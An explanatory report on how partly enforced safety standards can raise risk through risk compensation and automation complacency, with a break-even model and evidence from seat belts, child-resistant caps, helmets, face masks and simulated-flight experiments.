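# When a partly enforced safety standard leaves users worse off than no standard

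## What partial enforcement means and when it does harm

A safety standard is a written rule for how makers must build, test or label a product so that it hurts fewer people. Standards exist for medicine bottles, cars, food and websites, and more recently for chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) products. A standard is partly enforced when some of the products or companies it covers do not meet it.

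A partly enforced safety standard can leave people in more danger than no standard if they take less care because they believe it protects them, but much of the protection is missing. Half the compliance may therefore bring less than half the benefit. Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the gains from a 1966 American car-safety law by taking greater risks, as Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) recount in *Beneficial safety decreases*. How far compliance has to fall before a standard does harm depends mostly on how much less care people take.

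Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a "standard" is voluntary and a "technical regulation" is mandatory, though *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, criticises the definition as unclear. People ordinarily call both of them standards, and companies fall short of both, so nothing below depends on the difference.

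A certification mark is a seal or label that somebody uses to vouch that a product meets a standard. The American trademark statute, as published by GovInfo, defines it more strictly as a word, name, symbol or device that someone other than its owner uses to certify the origin, material, quality, accuracy or other characteristics of goods or services. So in law the mark's owner and the company that displays it are different parties. Shoppers also see seals that makers award to themselves, and may well read them the same way.

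Enforcement means anything that deters or prevents violations of the standard, such as tests before sale, later inspections, fines, and loss of the safety mark. The baseline is having no standard at all, including the care users would take without one. Comparison with a perfectly enforced standard would make almost any partly enforced one look poor, without showing whether people would be better off with none.

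### Four ways to enforce a standard partly

Some vendors may ignore the rule. Buyers then face a market in which only some products meet the standard. The compliance share, q, is the fraction that do.

A single vendor may also apply the rule unevenly. An AI company's safeguard against harmful output or use might block a request in one wording and let it through in another. Knowing the brand does not help the user much, because the good and bad cases come from the same company. Here q is a fraction of uses.

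Some certifiers grant marks without checks, in return for payment or on the maker's word. The mark looks the same on sound and poor products, and q is the fraction of *marked* products that comply.

A rule can also cover only part of a product. Even if every vendor obeys it, users may think it covers more than it does. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advisers, cites research on a web seal that certified a shop's business and security practices but also raised shoppers' expectations of the goods. The same problem arises in medicine with pills taken to prevent HIV infection. In *Risk-Taking and Rulemaking* (2013), Kristen Underhill notes that someone taking them may focus on HIV and neglect the likelier risks of herpes or chlamydia, which the pills do not reduce.

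### The break-even compliance share

We set the average user's risk without the standard to 1 and assume for now that users take as much care under the standard as they did before. A complying product then carries a risk of 1 − e, where e, the standard's effectiveness, is the fraction of risk it removes when care stays the same. A non-complying product still carries a risk of 1. If a share q of users have complying products, the average risk is q(1 − e) + (1 − q) = 1 − qe.

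Care may not stay the same. The economist Kip Viscusi, writing about child-resistant aspirin caps in *The Lulling Effect* (1984), noted that an engineering fix of this kind works provided that exposure to the hazard does not increase. People who feel protected often take less care or more risk, a response that researchers call risk compensation. Let the care factor, k, stand for how many times larger the risk becomes for that reason. If users cannot tell complying products from the others, they take the same reduced care with all of them, so k multiplies the whole average:

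relative risk = k(1 − qe)

The standard raises risk when this exceeds 1. Divide by k, rearrange, and the break-even condition comes out as

q < (1 − 1/k) / e

John Hause (2006), in *Economic Inquiry*, had already worked out precise conditions under which potential victims' reduced care more than cancels the direct effect of a safety policy. The analysis here adds the compliance share.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the standard removes 80% of the risk, so e = 0.8. Suppose also that users relax in proportion to b, the fraction of products they think meet the standard, with k = 1 + 0.8b. If they believe that 90% comply, k is 1.72. The condition then gives a threshold of (1 − 1/1.72)/0.8, or about 0.52, so users run more risk than they would with no standard whenever fewer than about 52% of products comply.

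If users' beliefs are accurate, then b = q and relative risk is (1 + 0.8q)(1 − 0.8q) = 1 − 0.64q². This does not exceed 1 at any level of compliance, because users who know that only a few products comply relax only a little.

However, accidents can rise even when people's beliefs are accurate. If people relax more readily, with k = 1 + 1.2q, relative risk is 1 + 0.4q − 0.96q², which exceeds 1 whenever compliance is below about 42%.

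| Compliance share | Users believe 90% comply | Accurate beliefs, k = 1 + 0.8q | Accurate beliefs, k = 1 + 1.2q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 30% | 1.31 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

In the column with accurate beliefs and the readier relaxation, risk peaks at about 4% above the baseline, near 21% compliance. In the column with a fixed belief in 90% compliance, it approaches 72% above the baseline as compliance falls towards zero. When beliefs are accurate and k = 1 + cq, risk can rise only if c is larger than e, meaning that users relax more than the standard's protection justifies.

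Weak standards are much easier to cancel out than strong ones. Even with full compliance, risk rises once k exceeds 1/(1 − e). Users would have to become five times as accident-prone to cancel out a standard that removes 80% of the risk, but only 1.25 times as accident-prone to cancel out one that removes 20%. A rule that covers only part of a product can therefore do harm even when every vendor obeys it. If users believe e is 0.8 and relax to k = 1.72, but e is really 0.2, their relative risk is about 1.38 at 100% compliance. Underhill makes the same observation about drugs of low efficacy, whose users can take only a little more risk before it outweighs the drug's protection.

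An average can also hide a bad outcome for a minority. Suppose 70% of products comply but users believe 90% do. Average risk is 0.76, a clear improvement. But users with a complying product face a risk of 0.34, while the other 30% face 1.72, because they take less care without getting the protection they expect. About two thirds of the remaining harm falls on that 30%.

### More accidents, and better off all the same

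The formula measures expected harm from accidents, which is different from whether people are worse off overall. Taking care requires time, attention and money, and sometimes means giving up pleasure. A user may knowingly accept less safety to have more of these things, and it would be odd to say that this choice leaves them worse off.

*The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) gives a numerical example. A disease costs its victim 10 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted for health), and a new treatment cuts that to 9. People choose how much care to take by weighing the cost of care against the expected loss. Before the treatment, they take enough care to keep the chance of illness at 0.2. Afterwards, because illness is less harmful, they take less care and the chance rises to 0.3. Expected loss therefore rises from 2 to 2.7.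 In the terms used above, k is 1.5 and e is 0.1, and 1.5 × 0.9 gives the same 35% increase. But the cost of care falls from 5 to 4.05, so the total burden falls from 7 to 6.75, and everyone is better off despite the higher expected loss from illness. The gain of 0.25 is even larger than the 0.2 they would have gained without changing their behaviour.

Underhill describes the same idea as a "protection surplus". If the HIV-prevention pills cut the risk of infection by about 70%, one user can keep all of that reduction, another can offset all of it by doing things she had avoided out of fear, and a third can do some of each. Underhill sees no persuasive ethical case for coercing users who understand the risks and endanger nobody else, even if their extra risk-taking cancels the whole medical benefit. Insurers see this differently because they pay for the drug and save money only when it prevents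 disease.

A simple argument underlies both cases. Suppose a user knows the compliance share and the effectiveness, affects nobody else, and pays no more than before. If she keeps her old level of care, her risk is 1 − qe, which is no higher than the baseline, so she would take less care only if she preferred the result. She needs to know only how many products comply, not *which* ones. Hoy and Polborn prove more generally that when people's actions have no effect on one another, an improvement in safety technology always leaves them better off once everyone has adjusted. This applies even to the users in the last column of the table. At 30% compliance they have about 3% more accidents than with no standard, but if they chose their level of care knowingly, they are still better off.

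Accident counts alone therefore cannot show whether a partly enforced standard has left its users worse off. Hoy and Polborn make the same point about the earlier economic work, noting that the size of the behavioural offset does not show whether a safety measure improved or worsened welfare.

### Where real losses come from

The argument about the informed user depends on her judging the risk correctly and on her old level of care still giving her at least as much safety as before. A real loss can occur only if at least one of these assumptions is false.

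A false belief removes the first. The simplest case is misplaced trust, meaning reliance on a protection that is absent or weaker than the user believes, as with the users above who believe in 90% compliance when it is 30%. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, Viscusi thought a net rise in risk was hard to obtain in a formal model but conceivable if people misjudge the probability of accidents. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz then built a model in which this can happen even when people are right about the standard. Each person picks a level of risk by trading the chance of harm against the chance of some benefit, such as arriving sooner. People underestimate risk most at middling levels and judge very low and very high risks fairly well. A safer environment can then lead them to move from a range they judge well to one they judge badly, where they run more risk than they meant to. The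 model proves that such cases exist, but finding out how common they are requires measurement.

In *False Sense of Security* (2018), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman writes that people feel safer when they know a precaution is in place. This becomes a problem when their sense of safety rises more than their actual safety. The problem is worst when the hazard is serious and every available precaution is weak, because people then ought to be taking several. He cites a 2017 survey of health workers who had had a flu-like illness, in which 45% of the vaccinated went to work anyway, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. Perhaps the vaccinated assumed they only had a cold. Sandman warns against relying too heavily on one study. He is also suspicious of the phrase "false sense of security", because people use it mainly to attack precautions they already dislike. In 2014, California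 repealed a rule requiring food workers to wear gloves, on the ground that gloves made them careless. Supporters of a rule almost never raise this objection to it. A serious claim that a precaution creates a false sense of security needs some evidence about what users believed and what they then did.

The second support can fail when people's choices harm others, even if everybody is perfectly informed. Hoy and Polborn change their example so that a person's chance of illness depends only 30% on her own care and 70% on everyone else's. The same improvement in treatment again leads everyone to take slightly less care. Each person's choice is sensible, but the others' choices leave her worse off. The chance of illness rises from 0.1 to 0.13, and the total burden on each person rises from 1.45 to 1.535.

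They also describe a treatment that works for only a fraction of people, none of whom can be sure whether they are in that fraction. This closely resembles a partly enforced standard whose complying products are perfectly safe, and the algebra is identical. With the same numbers, a standard makes everybody about 6% worse off if 10% of products meet it and everyone correctly believes that 10% do.

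Researchers disagree about which safety rules increase the harm to others. *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* argues that rules that make accidents less severe increase it, while rules that prevent accidents reduce it. Hoy and Polborn consider whether a safety feature makes careful driving more or less worthwhile. Better brakes probably make it more worthwhile to pay attention. Rumble strips at the edge of a road also prevent accidents, but they do part of the driver's job, so drivers may rest less often and endanger other people. Hoy and Polborn's test seems the better guide because, unlike the first, it explains how rumble strips could increase the harm to others.

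Bystanders can also suffer when riskier behavior becomes customary. Underhill imagines a road on which 30% of drivers wear seat belts and therefore drive five miles an hour faster, above the speed limit. Because drivers tend to match the traffic around them, the other 70% speed up too, without the protection of a belt.

Vendors may also react. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, one that makes a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can add safety, at a cost that grows with the square of the amount added, and they share revenue that grows with the safety of the final product. If all the cost and revenue parameters are 1, the revenue is split evenly and there is no rule, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If a rule then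 requires only the adapting company to bring the product to 0.49, the base-model maker can stop spending on safety, knowing that its partner must make up the whole amount. The base-model maker's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245. The partner complies because it still earns slightly more than it would by walking away, though almost nothing. The product ends up at 0.49, less safe than with no rule.

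A drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but by the same formulas, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety when the companies split revenue evenly, and a badly chosen one could lower it by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such floor exists however the two companies divide the revenue, provided that each gets a share. They assume strict penalties, so enforcement in their model is partial because the rule binds one company and not the other. If the rule instead binds both, with a floor of 0.5 for the base model and 1 for the final product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation, because neither has to worry that the other will skimp on safety.

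Attackers can do something similar. Suppose half of all devices meet a security standard that stops 80% of attacks, and half of the thwarted attackers move on to the other devices. Owners of those devices now face 1.4 times the baseline risk. Even if they know this, their old precautions no longer protect them as well as before. The average risk across all devices still falls to 0.8 times the baseline.

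A standard may also displace another protection. An informed user who drops her own precaution has made a trade, but she suffers a real loss when someone else drops it for her, such as a regulator who retires an older inspection because the new standard seems to cover the same ground. A standard can also reduce investment in better protection. Sandman cites a 2012 report by Michael Osterholm and colleagues, who argued that health authorities had oversold the seasonal flu vaccine and so weakened the incentive to fund a better one. Sandman acknowledges that citing the report is somewhat circular, since he had advised on it.

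Some standards create danger themselves. In that case e is negative, so every complying product adds risk and lax enforcement limits the harm. In other cases the danger comes from the mixture of compliance and noncompliance, as at a marked pedestrian crossing where some drivers stop and others do not. Either full compliance or none would remove that kind of hazard, which means that e changes sign as q grows.

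### When users can tell the products apart

This arithmetic assumes that users treat every product alike. If they can see which products comply, they relax only when using those, and their risk with them is k(1 − e). They take the same care as at the baseline with non-complying products, so their risk there stays at 1. The average can then exceed 1 only if k is larger than 1/(1 − e), so with an 80% effective standard, users would again have to become more than five times as accident-prone.

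That condition no longer depends on the compliance share, so users who can recognise the complying products are not made worse off by other vendors' noncompliance, however widespread it is. In the worked example, users who know that they hold a complying product have k = 1.8 and a risk of 0.36. At 30% compliance, the average risk is then 0.81, compared with 1.31 when users could not tell which products complied and believed that 90% did. Buyers can also look for complying products, which gives vendors a reason to comply.

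*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) turns this idea into a design rule for communication networks in which AI agents use software tools from many vendors. It proposes giving each tool a recorded trust status. Tools from vendors that do not take part would count as having unknown trust, and the network would treat them conservatively. The proposal derives from this a guarantee that "partial compliance cannot weaken safety for compliant vendors". Network operators could also make participation a condition of purchase. The guarantee applies to the design on paper and depends on software that keeps treating the unknown as unknown, which human shoppers do not reliably do.

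Visibility has other limits. If a certifier grants a mark without checking for compliance, users can see the mark but still cannot tell whether the standard was met. Visibility also helps less when people cannot choose whom they encounter, as with pedestrians and drivers.

### Limits of the formula

The break-even condition helps sort cases, but its results are only as good as the estimate of k, which is hard to measure. The values 0.8 and 1.2 in the example don't come from a study. The straight-line relation between belief and care is also a simplification. People may ignore a standard until they think most products meet it, and then become less careful all at once.

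The formula also uses a single care factor for everyone. If careful people seek out complying products and careless people end up with the rest, the average will be worse than k(1 − qe) suggests, because care drops most among the people with the least protection. Effectiveness can also depend on care. A safety device that works well at moderate speed may work badly for a driver who has sped up because of it, in which case e falls as k rises.

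Behaviour can also change in the opposite direction to the one expected. Sandman points out that people who take one precaution are often more likely to take others, partly because taking the first persuades them that they consider the risk serious. For example, someone who buys a burglar alarm is more likely to lock the windows. In that case k is below 1, and a partly enforced standard does better than its engineering alone would suggest.

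The formula may miss harm from products it doesn't cover. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), Viscusi attributed a rise in poisonings from uncapped products to habits that parents had picked up with capped ones. The formula also measures risk per user, so it misses changes in the number of users. A standard that makes a product seem respectable can attract people who would otherwise have avoided it, and total injuries can rise even as each user's risk falls.

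Beliefs and compliance also change over time. Users may learn from accidents, which brings b closer to q, but they learn slowly when accidents are rare. Many buyers also assume, even without a standard, that anything on sale must have passed some test. These buyers already take less care, so a new standard reduces their care by less, and even a poorly enforced one may do more good than the formula predicts.

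## Users who take less care because they feel protected

Risk compensation starts when people believe that a device or rule has already removed part of the danger. They then expect their own precautions to prevent less harm than before, but those precautions take just as much time or trouble, so some people stop taking them.

An example with invented figures shows how taking less care can leave users either safer or less safe. Suppose that storing painkillers on a high shelf cuts the yearly chance that a child swallows them from 6 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that a parent would pay $100,000 to prevent such a poisoning. Safe storage is then worth $40 a year to her. If the nuisance bothers her as much as losing $20, she uses the high shelf. Then a new safety cap comes out that she believes stops 80% of poisonings. Safe storage is now worth only $8 to her, so she leaves the bottle by the sink.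 If the cap works as well as she thinks, the risk is 1.2 in 10,000 and her child is safer than before. If the cap is faulty or somebody has left it off, the risk is 6 in 10,000, three times what it was before the caps. By the break-even condition, caps like these do harm on balance unless at least 83% of bottles have a working, closed cap.

People may also fail to notice the protection, or notice it but have nothing to gain by taking less care. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) reports a field test of child-resistant cigarette lighters with 200 people. The new design made people think that lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement.

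### Car safety rules and seat belts

The American car rules that Peltzman studied required seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that the rules made accidents less harmful to drivers and so encouraged them to take more risks. In his figures for deaths over time, the rules saved some car occupants, but nonfatal accidents increased and more pedestrians died, so total deaths did not fall. Drivers would only have had to become 20% more dangerous for this to happen.

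The finding did not hold up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined death rates that he should have kept separate and had used poor proxies. When Robertson distinguished deaths involving cars from those involving motorcycles, he found, using the same model, that regulation had saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still defends the theory, which he thinks his critics accept, and says the remaining dispute is about the size of the response in particular cases.

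American states later adopted seat belt laws at different times, which made a better test possible. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from every state and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997 and looked separately at deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Seat belts don't protect these people, so deaths among them should rise with belt use if belted drivers become careless.

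Earlier researchers had sometimes found that seat belt use and deaths rose together, but Cohen and Einav suspected that those researchers had cause and effect backwards. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so the pattern can appear even if belts make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the new laws had produced. As belt use rose, deaths among car occupants fell and deaths among other people did not change significantly.

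American seat belt laws were partly enforced, and only 68% of Americans wore belts in 1996. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, but by about 11 points where they could fine the driver only after stopping the car for something else. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Part of the gap could be due to risk compensation that pedestrian deaths would not reveal, since a driver who speeds on an empty road mostly endangers the people in the car, but Cohen and Einav did not measure this.

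Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. The stronger kind of law cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, while the effect of the weaker kind was smaller and depended on the statistical method. Their main models again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three out of four versions showed a significant rise in these deaths in states that had upgraded from the weaker law to the stronger one.

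Even so, the offset could hardly be complete. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. A 5% fall in occupant deaths would save 1,750 lives a year, so deaths among the others would have to rise by 35% to cancel it.

### Child-resistant caps

The strongest claim that a safety rule backfired concerns medicine bottles. In 1972 the US government began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. Other products in the same household had ordinary caps.

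Viscusi compared trends in poisoning among children under five before and after the rule, looking for a shift that sales could not explain. He found none for aspirin. For analgesics (painkillers) more broadly, *The Lulling Effect* reports that the rate rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. After allowing for higher sales, Viscusi attributed 47% of this increase to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. He estimated that the shift added 3,500 poisonings a year and concluded that the rule had been counterproductive on balance. He saw a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing agents. A year later, he used emergency-room data for particular products as well as national totals, and again found that poisonings had not shifted downward for products with safety caps and had risen for related products without them.

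Viscusi's figure of 3,500 refers to poisonings, most of which children survive. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reprints his conclusion accurately but then says that 3,500 more children *died* each year. That is impossible, because only 55 children under five died in 1989 from accidental poisoning by all medicines and household chemicals together, according to *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which administered the packaging rule. A column by John Stossel, which the Cato Institute quotes with approval, correctly refers to poisonings but says that aspirin poisoned 3,000 more children, when aspirin is the drug for which Viscusi found no change.

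Viscusi proposed two causes. Safety caps are awkward, so some parents left them off. Others trusted the caps and stored medicines less carefully. This carelessness could extend to bottles that had never had a safety cap, because people don't decide separately where to put each one. Viscusi calls this an "indivisibility" in precautions. A family that keeps its medicines in one cabinet, for example, puts either all of them or none of them within a child's reach.

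This spillover is hard to explain as a sensible choice. If the parent in the invented example also owns an uncapped bottle, safe storage is still worth $40 for that bottle alone, so she should keep using the high shelf for both. Viscusi also thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational decisions produced so large an effect. He thought it more likely that the caps had lulled parents into paying less attention to safety in general.

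The evidence for either cause is indirect. Viscusi inferred the change in parents' habits from the poisoning figures, and conceded in 1985 that he could not separate the rule's effect from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

Other figures from the period are much more favorable to the caps. Between 1974 and 1981, emergency-room visits by children under five fell from 48,000 to 34,000 for products under the packaging rules and rose from 51,000 to 56,000 for other products, according to *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children*, a 1983 bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control. Deaths from aspirin and its substitutes fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978.

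Viscusi's results are compatible with much of this. A rate that was already falling before 1972 can keep falling afterwards with no shift in the trend, in which case the caps may have added nothing. The emergency-room figures are also not adjusted for how much aspirin families kept at home. They begin in 1974, so they would miss any jump in poisonings from uncapped products in 1972 or 1973.

CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that child-resistant caps had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. The analysis allowed for the general fall in accidental child deaths, changes in how much of each drug people took, and a drop in deaths from children being given too much aspirin as treatment, which no cap could have prevented.

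Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, later published separate estimates for the two kinds of medicine. He found that the caps had cut child deaths from oral prescription drugs by about 45%, or some 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992, and from aspirin by about 34%, or some 90 deaths between 1973 and 1990. The aspirin figure is about five deaths a year, whereas the CPSC's earlier upper estimate works out at about fifteen. These results, too, depend a good deal on the model, and they come from the agency that ran the programme, but they all show a reduction in deaths.

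Viscusi counted poisonings, while Rodgers counted deaths. A cap that delays a child for a minute may let a parent step in after two tablets rather than twenty. The child still goes to hospital and appears in Viscusi's data as a poisoning, but survives. Rodgers also looked only at medicines that had safety caps, so his results cannot rule out that parents became less careful with other products.

Viscusi's extra poisonings can be roughly compared with Rodgers's prevented deaths by estimating how many of the poisonings were fatal. The CDC reported that about 20,000 young children a year were hospitalized after swallowing poisons between 1979 and 1982, or 300 for each child who died. That implies about 67 deaths a year. There were some 90,000 emergency-room visits in 1981, or about 1,350 for each death. If Viscusi's 3,500 extra poisonings were as likely to be fatal as the average emergency-room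 case, they caused two or three deaths a year. Rodgers's two estimates come to about 29 deaths prevented a year. The similar pattern that Viscusi saw in other products would add deaths, but it would have to add about ten times as many to cancel the gain.

The caps therefore probably saved lives, even if Viscusi was right about the extra poisonings. It is still unclear whether they increased the total number of poisonings.

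### Bicycle helmets

Opponents of helmet laws often argue that helmets make cyclists reckless. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* and found 23 studies with original data. Eighteen did not support the argument, three gave mixed results and two supported it. Ten found that people with helmets behaved more safely than people without them.

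The count is less decisive than it looks, because 16 of the 23 studies used surveys or crash records, which mostly compare people who choose to wear helmets with people who don't. Cautious people are probably more likely to buy a helmet, and this could hide a small increase in risk-taking when they wear it. The two supporting studies, both from the same laboratory, also have weaknesses. One measured how closely drivers passed a cyclist, who was also the study's author. In the other, volunteers wearing a helmet or a baseball cap inflated a balloon on a computer screen.

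Only three studies, all Norwegian, observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one, 35 people rode 400 metres downhill. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, and the others rode at the same speed either way. A second experiment, with 27 people, gave much the same result. Esmaeilikia and colleagues do not count this as support for the hypothesis that putting a helmet *on* makes people reckless. That seems a little strict, because regular wearers did ride faster with a helmet, though perhaps only because they felt uneasy without one. A helmet law matters most for people who would not otherwise wear a helmet, and they showed no response in either experiment. The third experiment also found no response among these people, even after they had had time to get used to a helmet.

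The largest difference in speed comes from Bordeaux, where researchers observed 1,798 people on borrowed bicycles. Men with helmets averaged 19.2 kilometres an hour, and men without them averaged 16.8. This difference appeared only in places where everyone rode slowly, and there was no difference among women. The riders had chosen whether to wear a helmet.

Even if the helmets caused that whole difference, it would be unlikely to cancel their benefit. A review by Jake Olivier, who also worked on the review of risky behaviour, and Prudence Creighton combined 40 studies covering 64,000 injured cyclists. As Crikey reported, helmet use was associated with 51% lower odds of a head injury and 69% lower odds of a serious one. Cyclists in helmets would need to crash about three times as often to suffer as many serious head injuries as they would without them.

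### Face masks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials worried that people wearing masks would stop keeping their distance. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, ran an experiment with more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris. An experimenter, with or without a mask, stopped a metre away from someone waiting at a red light and asked for directions. A colleague noted how close the pedestrian came. Pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. They were also 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to think the risk of infection was low.

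The same researchers put 64 people in virtual reality and asked them to walk up to a character who might have an infectious disease. Participants stopped 12% to 18% closer when the character wore a mask. The more the mask lowered someone's estimate of the risk, the closer that person went, and people whose estimate did not change kept their usual distance. This is unusually direct evidence that people take less care because they believe they are protected.

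Aranguren and colleagues then asked whether the lost distance could cancel the benefit of the mask. They assumed that masks only halve the risk, that people already stand unusually close, and that a mask brings them another 15 centimetres closer. Even under these unfavourable assumptions, masks reduced infections in every age group and for both sexes. These reductions were calculated rather than measured, and they also depend on an assumed curve relating distance to infection.

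Other researchers found that people who felt protected took just as much care, or more. Liebst, Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, coded security-camera footage of about 800 people in Amsterdam and Rotterdam. People with masks came within 1.5 metres of strangers about as often as people without them. The two cities also required masks in certain busy streets. Mask-wearing there rose from 3% to only 39%, and people came no closer together and crowded no more than in similar streets without the rule. In Germany, Seres, Balleyer and colleagues (2021), in *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that masks led people to keep more distance.

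People can also take less care by going out more, which none of these experiments would detect. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used location data from American mobile phones for the two weeks before and after each local mask order. After an order, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home (about 2% to 4%) and made more visits to restaurants, though some comparisons between neighbouring states showed the opposite. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether infections rose or fell overall. They also note that some people may have been overestimating the danger of going out, in which case the extra trips were partly a benefit.

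### How often the offset is complete

According to Bunk's *The Insidious Idea About “Safety” That Keeps Putting Us in Danger*, tests of risk compensation usually refute it or give ambiguous results, and any real effects tend to be small and specific. That is a fair summary of the evidence on seat belts, helmets and masks, where compensation was usually absent or partial and people sometimes became more careful. Viscusi's study of painkillers is the only one here in which the measured harm clearly exceeded the measured benefit, and the mortality studies suggest the opposite. These cases cannot reliably show what percentage of safety measures backfire, because researchers tend to study measures already accused of backfiring.

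Riskier behavior can fully offset a safety improvement when people gain a lot from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One racing, where a driver who brakes later may win. Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same. The response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in a driver's chance of dying once a crash had happened. Ordinary commuters may respond less than racing drivers, who know their cars very well, because commuters gain only a minute or two by speeding and may never think about the steering column.

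Compensation also depends on who receives the protection. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, a trade-magazine article from ISHN, describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused to wear seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. Studies of volunteers mostly miss the people who wear belts only because a law requires it. However, the Norwegian cyclists who didn't normally wear helmets showed no such change, so reluctant users don't always take more risks when protected.

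The strength of the protection matters too, though pedestrians in Paris did not relax their precautions nearly enough to cancel the benefit of even a mask that only halves the risk. The worst outcome is most plausible when the precaution people drop also guarded against a risk that the new protection does not cover. For example, keeping bottles on a high shelf guards against all of them, including any that lack the new protection.

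Nearly all this evidence comes from protections that people can see. A driver knows whether her belt is fastened, and a parent can check whether the cap is on. The evidence is therefore of little use for judging how much less care people take when they cannot tell whether a product complies.

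## Users who stop checking a system that usually works

Users of an automatic system often cannot see whether it is working properly at a given moment, so they have to check it against something else, such as a gauge, the road ahead or their own knowledge. If the system is usually right, nearly all of these checks turn out to be unnecessary, and many people check less and less. Researchers call this automation complacency.

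Complacency is a failure of attention. It differs from risk compensation, in which a user knowingly takes less care, such as by driving faster because her brakes are good. Someone supervising an automatic system may intend to check a gauge every few seconds but fail to, because she is busy and nothing has gone wrong for half an hour. The earlier argument that a well-informed user cannot lose from a partly enforced standard assumes that she takes as much care as she means to. If her attention slips, she can end up worse off even if she knows exactly how often the system fails.

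It can be hard to tell complacency from a sensible decision to check less often. Looking less often at a reliable instrument is sensible if it frees time for something more urgent, so a missed failure does not prove that the user was complacent.

### What makes people stop checking

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. People become complacent when they supervise an automated task while also doing manual ones, because the manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

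The review connects complacency with automation bias, which leads people who use an imperfect aid to make two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, someone follows the aid's advice even though other available information contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both.

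Much of this account goes back to an earlier experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to notice themselves. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

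After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring the system was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant.

The constant-reliability condition included routines that were steadily poor as well as steadily good, so the steadiness seems to have encouraged people to stop checking. This is a problem for a standard that a company applies unevenly, because if its product fails in the same small share of uses every month, nothing about its performance reminds users to check. People also tend to use protective systems while doing something else, often because the system makes that possible.

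### Imperfect aids compared with no aid

Comparing two kinds of automation can show when people stop checking, but testing whether they would be better off without the aid requires a group that works without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, included such a group in a simulated flight task, where the aid was a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. They concluded that people without the computer performed better than people who had it.

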